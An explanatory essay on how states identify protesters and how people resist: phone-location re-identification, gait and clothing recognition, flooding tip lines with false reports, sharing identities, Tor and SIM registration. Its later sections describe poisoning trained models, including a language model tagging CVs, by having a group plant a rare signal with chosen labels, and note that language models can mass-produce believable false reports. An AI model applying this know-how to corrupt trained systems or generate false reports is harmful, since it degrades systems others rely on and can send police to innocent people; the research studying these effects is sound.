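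Making the data coarser helped little. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness declined roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution, so halving uniqueness would require data about a thousand times coarser. To put a name to a unique record, however, an observer still needs outside knowledge of where a particular person was, such as dated posts on social media.

The main objection was that people look more distinctive in a sample of a million or so than they would in a whole country's data. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) replied in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records for a million people. With three points, the share of unique people fell only from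 98 per cent to 93 per cent as the sample grew from 100,000 people to a million.

El Emam's method assumes that everyone in the large dataset is either unique or has exactly one double. When Farzanehfar and colleagues used it to predict from 200,000 people to a million, it predicted that two points would single out 30 per cent of people, but the real figure was about 70 per cent. Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93 per cent of 60 million people. They also proved that the share is at least 22 per cent with four points and at least 87 per cent with five. The proof relies on the share falling more slowly as the dataset grows, so that a straight line continuing the current slope must lie below the true curve.

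El Emam's 1 per cent looks far too low, but neither the model nor the proof fits a march well, because both treat people as moving independently of one another. That is a reasonable approximation for a country on an ordinary day, but marchers move together. In a city of 8 million, knowing that someone spent three hours on a march of 100,000 removes only 6.3 bits of uncertainty about who they are. Three hourly readings reveal little more than one, because mostly the same phones appear in all three. If twenty of the marchers live near a particular antenna, one reading of the person's phone there that night removes another 12.3 bits.

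A phone therefore reveals the most before and after the march. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, a review, cites a finding that the two antennas a person uses most, probably those near home and work, could be enough to single out up to 35 per cent of users. Wi-Fi routers can also reveal where people are. In *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals*, the positions of about twenty routers per student were enough to locate the students 90 per cent of the time, even without location data from their phones.

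A state often has an easier task than these researchers did, because many countries require customers to register SIM cards in their own names. The police can then get a list of names from the antennas along the route, no matter what people wear. Iranian authorities have sent text messages to people whose phones they located near protests. Such a list may be enough to punish somebody for being there, but the police still have to connect one phone on the list with one figure in the video to punish somebody for breaking a window.

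### Recognising a walk

A marcher who leaves their phone at home can still be recognised by their walk. Gait software typically extracts a person's outline or joint positions from successive video frames and turns the sequence into a template like those used in face recognition.

Two large gait datasets come from ordinary public places. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) describes GREW, which covers 26,345 people and 882 cameras, and Gait3D, which comes from 39 cameras in a supermarket. The system in *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) ranked the right person first in 81.0 per cent of searches on GREW and 76.7 per cent on Gait3D. *BarbieGait* (2026) reports 80.2 and 76.5 per cent for a different system.

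These high scores probably overstate how well the software could find someone weeks later. All the GREW footage comes from a single day and the Gait3D footage from seven, according to *GaitSnippet* (2025), and *BarbieGait* notes that clothing varies little in either. Clothing matters because an outline includes the shape of a coat as well as the movement of the legs. The tests are therefore a fairly good guide to how software might follow someone from a march to a station, but a weaker guide to whether it would recognise them a month later in other clothes. In the part of an outdoor test that focused on clothing, the system in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) ranked the right person first 64.8 per cent of the time.

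Identification also becomes less accurate as the database grows, because every extra person is another chance of a wrong match. In an example from Rocher and colleagues, a technique is right 99 per cent of the time among 100 people and 80 per cent among 1,000, and their model predicts about 21 per cent among 10,000. Some techniques decline much faster than others. The model predicts that one face recognition system could pick the right person from everyone on Earth 62 per cent of the time, while software that identifies authors by their writing style gets much worse once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. Rocher and colleagues did not test gait recognition, so it may not scale as well as face recognition.

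Police have begun to say that they use gait analysis. In October 2026 an Indian crime squad arrested a man on suspicion of attacking an 82-year-old woman in her home, within four days of the attack. Officers said they had identified him by analysing his walk in footage from more than 80 cameras, according to The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026). They also used "AI tools and technical data", so it is impossible to tell how much the gait analysis contributed. The man was also not hiding in a crowd of people dressed like him.

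### Whole bodies from a kilometre away

The most demanding published tests come from BRIAR, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. It aims to identify people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from watchtowers and drones, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025).

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system built for the programme. It tracks each person through the video, sharpens the face if the air has blurred it, and makes separate templates for face, gait and body shape. It then combines the three scores, giving more weight to those it rates as higher quality. The researchers tested it on 1,619 video tracks of 424 people, filmed from long distances (up to a kilometre) or high angles. They also added 675 other people to the database as distractors.

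| Signal | Right person in top 20, face hidden | Right person in top 20, face visible | Missed in open search, face hidden | Missed in open search, face visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.9% | 80.0% | 82.5% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 90.6% | 93.2% | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 79.1% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 83.1% |
| All three | 91.0% | 95.5% | 69.3% | 44.9% |

"Face hidden" covers any clip in which the face was blocked, too small or otherwise unusable, so it is only a rough guide to masks. Everyone searched for in the top-20 test is in the database, but an open search may be for someone who isn't, so the system must also be able to report no match. Liu and colleagues set the threshold for reporting a match so that 1 per cent of searches for people outside the database produced a false match.

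With faces hidden, the same system puts the right person among its first twenty candidates 91 per cent of the time but misses 69 per cent of the people it should report. The top-20 figure matters to a detective who has a closed list of suspects and time to check twenty of them. The miss rate is more relevant to a camera meant to raise an alert when a wanted person walks past, and it is poor. The top-20 figure also depends on the small database. Each search covered about 880 people, so twenty candidates were 2.3 per cent of them. The same percentage of a crowd of 100,000 would be about 2,300 people.

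The table also shows that extra sensors can add less than the simple arithmetic suggests. With faces hidden, gait alone put the right person in the top twenty 90.6 per cent of the time, and adding the other two signals raised this by only 0.4 percentage points. Combining the signals helped more in the open search, where it reduced misses from 78.3 to 69.3 per cent. The benefit was larger when the face was visible, presumably because a face contains information that the body does not.

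These systems are improving quickly. The previous version of FarSight, presented in 2024, missed 91.1 per cent of people with hidden faces. Commercial products seem to lag behind. When NIST tested face recognition on BRIAR video in 2025, with one good frontal photograph of each person in the database, FarSight missed 32 per cent and two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 per cent.

Limited computing power may slow a state down for a while. FarSight processes seven frames of high-definition video a second on one professional graphics card, so an hour of ordinary footage at 25 frames a second would take about three and a half hours to process. Storage is not an obstacle, because the templates for 100,000 people would fit into about 4 gigabytes.

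Gait recognition would probably be harder in a dense march than in these recordings, because marchers block the camera's view of one another's legs. Distance is another problem. *SAS-VPReID* (2026) warns that methods based on body shape can fail when the image is very blurred or has too few pixels.

### Following a coat from camera to camera

Re-identification from one camera to the next works very well when people don't change clothes. The system in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) ranked the right person first in 96.5 per cent of searches on Market-1501, a dataset of about 1,500 people recorded by six cameras at a campus supermarket in Beijing.

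Clothes account for much of that success. Researchers often report mean average precision, which reaches 100 when the software ranks every picture of the right person above all pictures of anyone else. The same system scored 92.5 on Market-1501 but 46.2 on PRCC, in which people change clothes. Other differences between the datasets may explain part of the drop. In *QA-ReID* (2026), partial versions of another system ranked the right person first 55 to 58 per cent of the time on PRCC, and 34 to 38 per cent on LTCC, in which people wear up to 14 outfits.

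Even these results come from small groups. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) lists 221 people in PRCC and 152 in LTCC. It also describes a larger dataset, DeepChange, with 1,121 people on 17 outdoor cameras. If software so often fails to match someone among a few hundred people after a change of clothes, it is very unlikely to match people reliably in a city. It may still save the police time by sorting candidates for a human to check.

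Re-identification is also harder in new locations. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) compared 11 models on 9 datasets and found that conventionally trained models do best on footage like their training data but "crumble" on footage from elsewhere. Models trained to connect pictures with text held up surprisingly well, although they weren't trained for re-identification.

Models of that kind also make it possible to search by description. An officer can type "tall man, grey trousers, blue rucksack" and get a list of matching figures, without a picture of the suspect. The difficulty is that ordinary attributes fit many people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calculates how large a population can be before a system that counts matching attributes is likely to flag an innocent person. Suppose that it checks k attributes, each of which fits a random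 person with probability p, so that an innocent person matches λ = kp of them on average. If the system flags anyone with at least c times that many matches, the critical population is roughly

√λ × e^(λD), where D = c ln c − c + 1

With 100 attributes that each fit one person in ten, λ is 10. A system that flags people with 20 matches reaches its critical size at about 150 people, whereas one that requires 30 matches reaches it at about 1.3 million. Strict searches can therefore work in very large crowds, but only if the video is good enough to show that many attributes. People who dress alike make this harder, since every attribute of their shared outfit fits all of them.

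Roadside cameras read number plates, and the vehicle register gives the owner's name. The owner may not have been driving, and a car parked near a march doesn't prove that anyone in it took part. But plates can still supply the lists for an intersection attack, and dressing alike doesn't prevent such an attack.

### Inside the crowd and on the way home

A uniform protects people best in the middle of a crowd, where it makes it hard to tell who did what. The closest thing to a direct test is DanceTrack, a set of 100 videos, mostly of group dancing, in which similar-looking people cross paths and block each other from view (*Beyond the Image Plane*, 2026). Leading trackers score about 80 out of 100 for detecting the dancers but only 46 to 59 for keeping their identities apart (*The generator is the tracker*, 2026).

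If tracking software confuses two marchers in black after one of them breaks a window, it will follow the wrong person home. Marchers move more predictably than dancers, but there are many more of them. An analyst can correct the software's mistakes by going through the footage frame by frame, so in a well-filmed crowd, dressing alike may make it more work to identify people without preventing it.

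Re-identification methods rely mainly on the colour, texture and style of clothes. Xu, He and colleagues noted in *Black Re-ID* (2020) that black clothing removes much of this information. They built a network that detects black clothing and then gives more weight to the head and shoulders, where hair, glasses and face still differ. It outperformed the other methods of its time on people in black. Wearing a uniform therefore protects people much less if their heads are bare.

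The most relevant footage comes from Iran and Iraq. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of pictures of 1,847 people from 19 cameras, chosen to include religious gatherings where most people wear black. On this dataset, two leading models scored 51 and 38 points lower in mean average precision than on Market-1501. They scored 23 and 22 points lower than on MSMT17, a university campus dataset that is harder than Market-1501.

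The dataset also has awkward camera angles, changing light and women in hijab, and the overall scores combine all of these, so the whole drop can't be attributed to black clothing. Training on the new footage raised the share of searches in which the right person came first by about 40 per cent. Part of the original weakness therefore came from unfamiliarity with such footage, which a state can remedy by training on footage from its own cameras.

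The researchers also had to match people by hand to label the dataset. A model ranked the candidates for them by appearance and time between sightings, and the right person was consistently among the first ten. A police analyst could work the same way, and dressing alike does not hide the time between sightings.

Timing is most revealing at the edges of the crowd. A protester who leaves through a station with 5,000 others in black is hard to follow, but has almost no anonymity left after turning alone into a side street, whatever they are wearing. If a camera near their front door then records them, the police can trace their route backwards from there.

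Changing clothes can stop cameras from tracking someone, as the poor scores on PRCC and LTCC suggest, but only if the cameras miss the change and other people are changing too. If a single person in black enters a public toilet and a single person in a yellow jacket comes out two minutes later, an observer can connect them without software. A phone can also connect two outfits that cameras would treat as two people, because it follows the same route as its owner before and after the change.

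Dressing alike hides people only when enough of them do it. Among 100,000 marchers in black, black clothing doesn't help identify who broke a window. If only ten people in a city of a million are wearing the outfit, it narrows the candidates from a million to ten. Each of them loses 16.6 bits of anonymity, as much as the march provided. The same clothes can also show that their wearer belonged to the group, and Hong Kong prosecutors used black clothing as evidence that defendants had taken part in a riot.

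## Flooding databases and reporting lines with false data

Besides wearing masks or matching clothes to affect what cameras record, people can add false entries to a search log, a tip line or the examples used to train software. They can do this without going out in public, and one person with a script can send thousands of entries. But the database's owner can delete them just as easily, so the tactic's success depends largely on whether the false entries look like the true ones.

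### One doubtful record or an unreliable system

People who send false data may want to cast doubt on a particular record. For example, if software on a woman's laptop keeps sending random searches, a search for an abortion clinic in her history may not be hers. They may instead want to make a whole system so unreliable or slow to use that its owner stops relying on it.

A tactic can achieve one of these aims without achieving the other. Good decoys can protect the woman even if the search company has a billion other users and never notices her. False reports may overwhelm a tip line, but every true report that an officer does read remains as dangerous as before to the person it names.

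Filtering also affects the two aims differently. If an advertising company discards the clicks from an account that clicks on everything, the account's owner gets what she wanted, because the company no longer has a usable profile of her. But the company's data about everyone else is no worse than before.

### Decoy searches and automatic clicks

TrackMeNot, the browser extension that sends fake searches, mainly serves the first aim. Suppose that 2 per cent of its users search for an illness in a given week because they have it, and that the tool sends the same search from 10 per cent of the others. An observer who sees the search can be only 17 per cent sure that it is real. But real interests persist, and if patients search for the illness three weeks in a row while the tool picks new decoys each week, only 1 in 1,000 of the other users will show the same pattern. The observer's confidence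 then rises to 95 per cent.

Tests of TrackMeNot found weaknesses of this kind. In 2010 the computer scientists Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena mixed its decoys with real searches from logs that AOL had released. Ordinary machine-learning software, given a short history of a user's searches, could pick out many of the later real ones. Two years later Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues grouped searches by meaning, which also separated a good share of the real ones from the decoys. A search company has more information than either team had, because it also sees what people click on afterwards.

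AdNauseam, a later extension from some of the same developers, hides adverts from its user and clicks on them all in the background. This both spoils the user's profile and makes advertisers pay for worthless clicks. The pattern should be easy to detect, because no human clicks on every advert. To test whether Google filtered out the automatic clicks, the developers ran their own adverts through its network, and found that Google billed for at least some of them. The test covered only one company's filter at one time. An advertising network also earns money from clicks, so it has less reason to remove false ones than a police force has to remove false tips.

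### The VOICE hotline

The best public evidence on the flooding of a government line comes from VOICE, the US hotline for victims of crimes by immigrants. Laufer and Grupen analysed 5,164 of its call logs from 2017. They used a small language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each log into a list of numbers, so that logs with similar meanings had similar lists. They then compressed the lists with a program called UMAP and used another, HDBSCAN, to find groups of similar logs.

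Seven of the groups looked like true reports. Many of the others were obviously false, with callers describing UFOs and extraterrestrials, giving their opinion of the government, insulting the operator, playing music or staying silent. The false reports covered more topics and were longer than the true ones, which Laufer and Grupen attribute to callers trying to waste the operators' time.

The researchers also measured how well the false reports were disguised. They averaged the number lists of all the true reports and found that false reports lay considerably further from that average than true ones. When they sorted each kind of report into between 1 and 100 groups, the false ones always formed looser groups.

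Laufer and Grupen were surprised that the false reports, taken as a whole, were only slightly more scattered than the true ones, although they covered many more subjects. They conclude that callers had coordinated and were using similar wording. That is plausible, but a line for reporting "aliens" invites one joke in particular, and many callers could have thought of it independently.

The finding that false reports were easy to separate applies only to those that someone could recognise as false. Laufer and Grupen think a quick human look at the groups is enough to label obvious spam accurately. But a call about an invented, believable burglary would have landed among the true reports, so the logs can't show how many convincing false reports VOICE received.

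Spam that is easy to delete can still burden an agency. An operator has to answer a phone call and listen to some of it before there is a log to analyse, so a joke about UFOs takes up a line that a real caller might have wanted. The same joke typed into a web form is almost no burden. The VOICE callers probably did burden the agency while they were calling, but their entries in the database were easy to clean up.

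### Language models as writers and as filters

Laufer and Grupen warned in 2022 that language models such as GPT-3 might let campaigns submit many reports that resemble true ones. Much better models are now cheap and widely available. One person can ask for a thousand believable reports, each with different wording and details, so they need not share the similar phrasing that gave away the VOICE callers.

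An invented example shows how much the plausibility of false reports could matter. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 sincere reports and 9,000 false ones, and its staff can follow up 1,000. If the false reports are crude, a filter removes 99 per cent of them and wrongly discards 1 per cent of the sincere ones. If they are plausible, the filter removes only 60 per cent of them and discards 10 per cent of the sincere ones.

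| | Crude false reports | Plausible false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere reports left after filtering | 990 | 900 |
| False reports left after filtering | 90 | 3,600 |
| Share of remaining reports that are sincere | 92% | 20% |
| Sincere reports among the 1,000 followed up | 917 | 200 |
| False reports among the 1,000 followed up | 83 | 800 |

Plausible reports from the same number of callers cut the agency's useful work by nearly four-fifths. But the agency has language models too, and Sentence-BERT is a tiny one by current standards. A larger model can read every report, look for contradictions, and compare names, addresses and dates with government records. It can also do some of the follow-up, so the limit of 1,000 would no longer hold.

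The agency knows which past reports led to an arrest and can train a filter on them, whereas a forger usually has to guess what a true report looks like. The VOICE logs were public, however, so a forger could have copied their style. The agency also sees details that a language model can't disguise, such as the caller's number, the time of the call, and how many reports came from the same device. A campaign with thousands of real participants, each sending a few reports from their own phone, would be much harder to filter than one person with a script. An agency can also accept reports only from people it has approved, as Iran does with its Nazer app for reporting women who break the headscarf law.

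### People named in false reports

Officers would follow up the 800 false reports in the last row of the table by visiting people's homes. If the names and addresses are invented, a check against official records will catch most of the reports before anyone leaves the office. The false reports most likely to pass this check are about real people who haven't agreed to take part.

False reports can cause serious harm. Laufer and Grupen distinguish those meant to damage a reporting system from those meant to hurt a particular person, such as "swatting", in which a caller invents a bomb threat or shooting so that armed police go to the victim's home. People have died as a result. The officers at the door cannot tell whether the caller wanted to hurt the resident or only to waste police time. On an immigration line, a fictitious crime at a real address could also bring officers to a household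 where someone has no papers, which most of the VOICE callers presumably wanted to prevent.

False reports also take up time that an agency could spend on true ones. Laufer and Grupen treat flooding a controversial line as potentially legitimate, depending on the social context. But people who have been robbed or attacked may call even a line that its opponents consider illegitimate, and in the example above the agency never gets to 700 of the 900 sincere reports that pass the filter.

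A campaign can avoid harming bystanders by sending reports that name nobody, but such reports are the easiest to discard. They still use up an operator's time on a telephone line, though they achieve very little on a web form with a good filter.

### How a small group can change what software learns

Some systems learn from the data people send as well as storing it. A group can try to change what such a system learns by changing the data its members send. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large the group has to be to succeed. They were considering gig workers and other users of online platforms, whose data the company uses to train software that sorts or ranks them.

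A share α of the population joins the group. Each member adds the same signal to their data, for example an unusual character in a CV, and also gives the data a label of the group's choice, such as "database administrator". The group wants the software to apply that label to any CV that contains the character. Its success, S(α), is the probability that this happens for a randomly chosen person who adds the signal. If the software makes the best possible prediction from the data it sees, then

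S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ

Here ξ is the share of people outside the group whose data already carries the signal, and Δ measures the competition from other labels. Δ is the largest gap, among unaltered records with the signal, between the probability of the most common label and that of the group's label. It is 0 if the group's label is already the most common, and 1 at worst.

If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, 1 in 1,000 other people happen to use its signal, and Δ has its worst-case value of 1, the first factor is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the guarantee is 1 − 99 × 0.001 × 1, or about 90 per cent. The guarantee is this high because the group supplies most of the records with the signal. In a database of 100,000 people, it supplies 1,000 such records, all with the same label, and the other 99,000 people supply only 99. The 98,901 records without the signal do not affect what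 the software learns about it.

The guarantee therefore depends on the signal being rare. It rises to 99 per cent if 1 in 10,000 people already use the signal, but falls to 1 per cent if 1 in 100 do. These figures are lower bounds, so a group may do better.

Real software doesn't make perfect predictions. The original proof for imperfect software contained a mistake, which the mathematician Etienne Gauthier pointed out and Hardt and colleagues later corrected. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that replaces Δ with (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) when the learner's label probabilities are off by up to ε. With an error of 5 per cent, the guarantee in the example falls only from 90 to 88 per cent.

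Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to tag CVs with up to ten computing skills. Members of the group inserted a rare dash every 20 words in their CVs and changed the labels. The group consistently succeeded with fewer than 125 CVs, well under 0.5 per cent of the training data.

Members who could change only the text, and not the label, had to alter about 10 per cent of the CVs that already had the label they wanted, or between 1 and 5 per cent of all the data, depending on the skill. They could get the skill onto the software's list of predictions, but could not reliably make it the top one.

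### Making software ignore something

A planted signal makes software notice something new. People who fear surveillance more often want the opposite, for example software that ignores which mosque somebody attends. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal. Success now means that the software makes the same prediction whether or not it has the information. Each member leaves their features as they are but changes their label to the one that would be most likely if nobody knew about the mosque. The guarantee is

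S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/α) × τ − ε/((1 − ε)α)

where τ is how much the information changes the probability of a label, averaged over the population and taking, for each person, the label that changes most. With perfect software the last term disappears. If the information shifts probabilities by 10 percentage points on average, a group of 1 per cent gets a guarantee of 1 − 198 × 0.1, which is far below zero and so worthless. For 90 per cent success, the formula asks for two-thirds of the population. If the information shifts probabilities by only 1 point, it still asks for 17 per cent.

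Almost no other data conflicts with a planted signal, because hardly anyone else uses it. To erase a signal, however, the group has to outweigh what the software learns from everyone else's ordinary data. A group smaller than the formula's figure might still succeed, since that figure is sufficient but not necessary. But erasure works best on information that already barely mattered.

To choose the right label, members must also know how labels depend on everything else in the data, which they can estimate only by pooling their records. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) provides guarantees that a group could calculate from these pooled records before taking any risk. The paper's bound for erasing is usually impractical because there are too many combinations of features to estimate.

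The guarantee is more useful for planting false data. In a simulated database of a million car reviews, it required about 10 per cent of users to give one class of SUV a bad rating, though just under 5 per cent was enough in practice. Gauthier and colleagues also found that, for a given percentage, groups on larger platforms get better guarantees because they have more members and so more data to estimate from.

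### Rival groups, careless members and privacy protection

These results assume one group whose members all follow instructions. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with two groups that wanted different labels and used different characters. Each group had close to 100 per cent success when it acted alone, but when both acted, one group's success could fall to nearly 25 per cent.

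The cause seems to have been the tokenizer, the program that divides text into units before a language model processes it. It treated the two characters as the same unit, which neither group would have known, so the software was learning contradictory things about a single signal. With another pair of characters, which the tokenizer treated as separate units, the second group did no harm and helped slightly when few people took part.

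The formula from Battiloro and colleagues accounts for this by subtracting a further penalty. For accurate software, the penalty is the overlap between the groups' signals multiplied by the size of the rival groups relative to one's own. If two groups of equal size use signals that look identical, the overlap and the relative size are both 1, so the penalty is 1 and the guarantee disappears. There is no penalty if the groups want the same label. A follow-up by Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), derives bounds that a group can calculate even if it knows little about the others.

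Careless members can do as much damage as rivals. In experiments by Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, some members used the wrong character or put it in the wrong places, and in the worst cases success fell from nearly 100 per cent to under 60 per cent. A group of 0.25 per cent of the population, with 10 per cent of its members making mistakes, did better than a group of 0.5 per cent with 40 per cent making mistakes, even though the larger group had more members who got it right (0.30 per cent of the population against 0.225 per cent). The members who made mistakes must therefore have weakened the signal rather than merely failed to add to it. The researchers point out that infiltrators could have the same effect, a tactic that might be useful to a police force.

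Some protections for individuals also make groups less effective. Differential privacy guarantees that a trained model would be almost the same with or without any one person's record. Developers commonly provide it by capping how far each record can move the model at each training step, then adding random noise. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory and in experiments that both measures reduce a group's influence, though a group can still succeed under fairly strict settings. A state could adopt differential privacy for good reasons and incidentally make its systems harder for groups to influence.

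### Does the theory apply to a police database?

Most of the theory applies only to systems that keep learning from data the public supplies, such as software that ranks tip-offs by how past ones turned out. That excludes the databases that matter most to a protester, such as registers of number plates or passport photographs, which police use to look people up. A false entry in one of these may protect or endanger the person it concerns, but it doesn't change how the software treats anyone else, however many people add false entries.

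Battiloro and colleagues describe a related case, in which a city trains software on neighbourhood records and forum posts to decide whether an area gets street trees or a cooling centre. If city staff assign the labels, residents can change only the features, by writing posts. Similarly, members of the public can put an odd phrase in a report to police, but an officer decides whether the report was worth investigating.

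The guarantee is weaker when labels are fixed. For perfect software, Karan and colleagues restate the bound in *Sync or Sink* as 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ, where p is the lowest probability, for any kind of record, that the record has the label the group wants. Suppose that 1 per cent of people (α) add a signal that 1 in 10,000 others use (ξ), and want the label "no action". If officers take no action on at least half of every kind of record, the guarantee is 99 per cent. If they take no action on only 1 per cent of some kind of record, the guarantee falls to 1 per cent. The people with the most to fear from the police are likely to have records of that kind.

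The theory also assumes that members are a random sample of the population. Gauthier and colleagues give the example of a campaign against SUVs, where supporters probably own fewer SUVs than other people do. Political opponents of a government differ from their neighbours in ways that a police database may well record. Battiloro and colleagues show that their 2026 bounds still hold when members differ from the population, but with an added error term that grows with the difference.

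A larger problem is that a good signal identifies the people who use it. In the database of 100,000 people, 1,000 members and 99 others had the signal, so anyone with it is 91 per cent likely to belong to the group. A freelancing platform that discovers the odd dash can delete it or close some accounts, but police who found the signal in that database would have a list of about 1,100 suspects, very few of them innocent. A rarer signal works better on the software but gives the people who carry it a smaller anonymity set.

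## Sharing and swapping identities

People can also spoil a database without putting anything false in it. The Christian Science Monitor describes discount-card exchanges in which shoppers put all their purchases on the same cards. Every purchase is real and the shop's totals are correct, but the list under one card number no longer describes one person's diet or health.

People can share an identifier by using it at the same time, as a family does with a streaming account. They can also swap identifiers, so that each has one user at a time but the user keeps changing, as when people at a meeting draw SIM cards from a bag.

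Loyalty cards are easy to swap because shops give the discount to whoever holds the card. Techdirt's *Identity Swapping to Confuse the Database Marketers* describes shoppers who signed up under false names, often famous ones, and passed the cards around. The industry wasn't very worried. A few swappers barely change a shop's sales figures, and anyone who paid with a bank card gave the shop another way to recognise them.

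A collective name is a signature that anyone can use, so it doesn't identify the author. From 1994, Italian artists and activists published hoaxes and essays as Luther Blissett, a name borrowed from an English footballer. Hackers and protesters later used the name Anonymous in much the same way. A shared name doesn't hide other traces, however. In December 2010, supporters of Anonymous flooded PayPal's website with traffic, using a program that left their internet addresses visible. US prosecutors later charged fourteen people over the attack.

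### Ten people on one transit card

Suppose ten people carry copies of one transit card, and the operator logs the time and station of each entry and exit. In a month with 20 working days, the log contains about 400 commuting trips and perhaps 60 others, all under one number. The operator can tell that the card has more than one user if two taps occur a minute apart at distant stations.

An analyst can separate the users by grouping morning trips that have the same start and end stations. A trip from Park to Docks appears almost every working day, with the reverse trip in the evening, so one user probably lives near Park and works near Docks. Nine other pairs of stations reveal the other nine users. If the network has 100 equally popular stations, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least two of the ten users live near the same one. But there are 9,900 possible pairs of home and work stations,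 and the chance that at least two users share the same pair is less than half a per cent.

The analyst can then assign the remaining trips. If somebody travels from Park to a demonstration on a Saturday, that person is probably the Park–Docks commuter. Any of the ten could have made a trip between two stations that nobody uses regularly, which leaves 3.3 bits of anonymity. If four of them were passing through gates elsewhere at the time, six candidates and 2.6 bits remain. To name the commuter, the analyst still needs outside information, such as the home addresses of people who work near Docks.

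Swapping ten separate cards every week would hardly help. If card 3 shows the Park–Docks commute one week and card 7 shows it the next, the analyst can follow the commuter from card to card. Regular habits identify people for the same reason that a few points single out most phone users.

Analysts cannot use travel routines to tell apart the people sharing a transit card if those people have the same routine or none. When ten students travel between the same hall of residence and campus, any of them could have made each trip, and people with irregular work may not repeat any journey often enough to form a pattern. The analysis is also harder on buses where passengers tap only when they board. Analysts normally guess where someone got off from where they next got on, but the next tap on a shared card is probably another person's. Even then, police can compare the time of a tap with video from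 the gate or the bus. Some protesters in Hong Kong avoided leaving a card record by buying single metro tickets with cash.

### Networks that mix traffic

Tor gives its users a shared identity, because a website receives many people's requests from the same volunteer-run server. Each message is wrapped in several layers of encryption and passes through a chain of these servers. Each server removes one layer, and no single server can reveal both who sent the message and where it is going.

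Dingledine and Mathewson, two of Tor's designers, explain in *Anonymity Loves Company* that nobody can build an anonymity network just for themselves. If a company ran a private one, anyone who saw traffic leave it would know that the sender worked there. In the Tor Project's slides *2009 FBI Online Anonymity with Tor*, a competitor who sees such traffic concludes, "It's somebody at AliceCorp!" A police force that wants to browse a suspect's website unnoticed therefore needs ordinary citizens on the same network.

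A large number of users is not enough if some are much more likely suspects than others. Dingledine and Mathewson compare an observer who suspects Alice, Bob and Carol equally with one who is 98 per cent sure it was Alice. The anonymity set has three members in both cases, but the first observer's uncertainty is 1.6 bits and the second's is about 0.16.

The users should also have varied reasons for using the network. Dingledine and Mathewson imagine someone who shares a network only with a thousand Communists. Nobody can tell which messages are theirs, but everyone assumes they are a Communist. If the other users are instead a thousand random citizens, including cancer survivors and privacy enthusiasts, using the network reveals little about anyone. A powerful opponent is also less likely to try to unmask everybody to find a few people if the network has a harmless reputation.

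Users should differ in who they are, but they need to behave alike on the network. Early anonymous email systems let people choose their own encryption method and how much padding to add to a message, so anyone who made an unusual choice stood out. One user's mistakes can also reduce the protection of others. If Bob's misconfigured computer reveals every website he is about to visit, an observer who sees an anonymous visit without such a leak can rule him out.

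The strongest system is a poor choice if few people will put up with it, because each user then has a smaller crowd to hide in. Some email networks delay messages so that an observer who watches the whole network cannot match those going in with those coming out, but few people would wait half an hour for a web page. Tor is fast enough for browsing, but someone who watches both ends of a connection can match the timing, however many other people are using the network. Dingledine and Mathewson argue that the faster system may still be safer against a weaker opponent, because it attracts a bigger crowd. Users can't easily check how big that crowd is, since an attacker can sign up under many false identities to make the network look busier.

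Bitcoin's public, permanent ledger lists payments under pseudonyms, and users have tried mixing their coins to make those payments harder to trace. *Obfuscation in Bitcoin* (Narayanan and Möser, 2017) describes services that pool many users' coins and pay them out again, which obscures who paid whom. But the police could demand customer records from the exchanges where people buy and sell bitcoins, and compare them with the ledger. As with the transit card, investigators learned most where a pseudonymous record could be linked to someone's ordinary life.

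### Registered SIM cards and face checks

Governments can make identities harder to share by requiring people to prove who they are. About 160 governments require buyers of prepaid SIM cards to register, according to GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* (2024). GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, opposes compulsory registration. It says there is no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime, and warns that registration could create an underground market in stolen or fraudulently registered cards. In 2012, the European Commission asked member states for evidence of benefits and concluded that a single EU approach would bring no benefits, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*.

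SIM registration could fail against criminals and still work against protesters. Someone planning a robbery has a strong reason to find an illegal SIM card, whereas most people on a march carry the phone they use every day.

The buyer of a registered SIM card can still give it to someone else. A face check when the account is opened doesn't prevent this, because it shows only who opened the account. China has required a face scan for new SIM cards since December 2019 (McGregor, *Want a SIM Card in China?*, 2019). Vietnam introduced face checks for new registrations in April 2026 (Biometric Update, *Vietnam mandates face biometrics for mobile device registration*), and Indonesia planned to make them compulsory for new cards from July 2026 (Biometric Update, *Indonesia rolling out biometric SIM card registration in 2026*).

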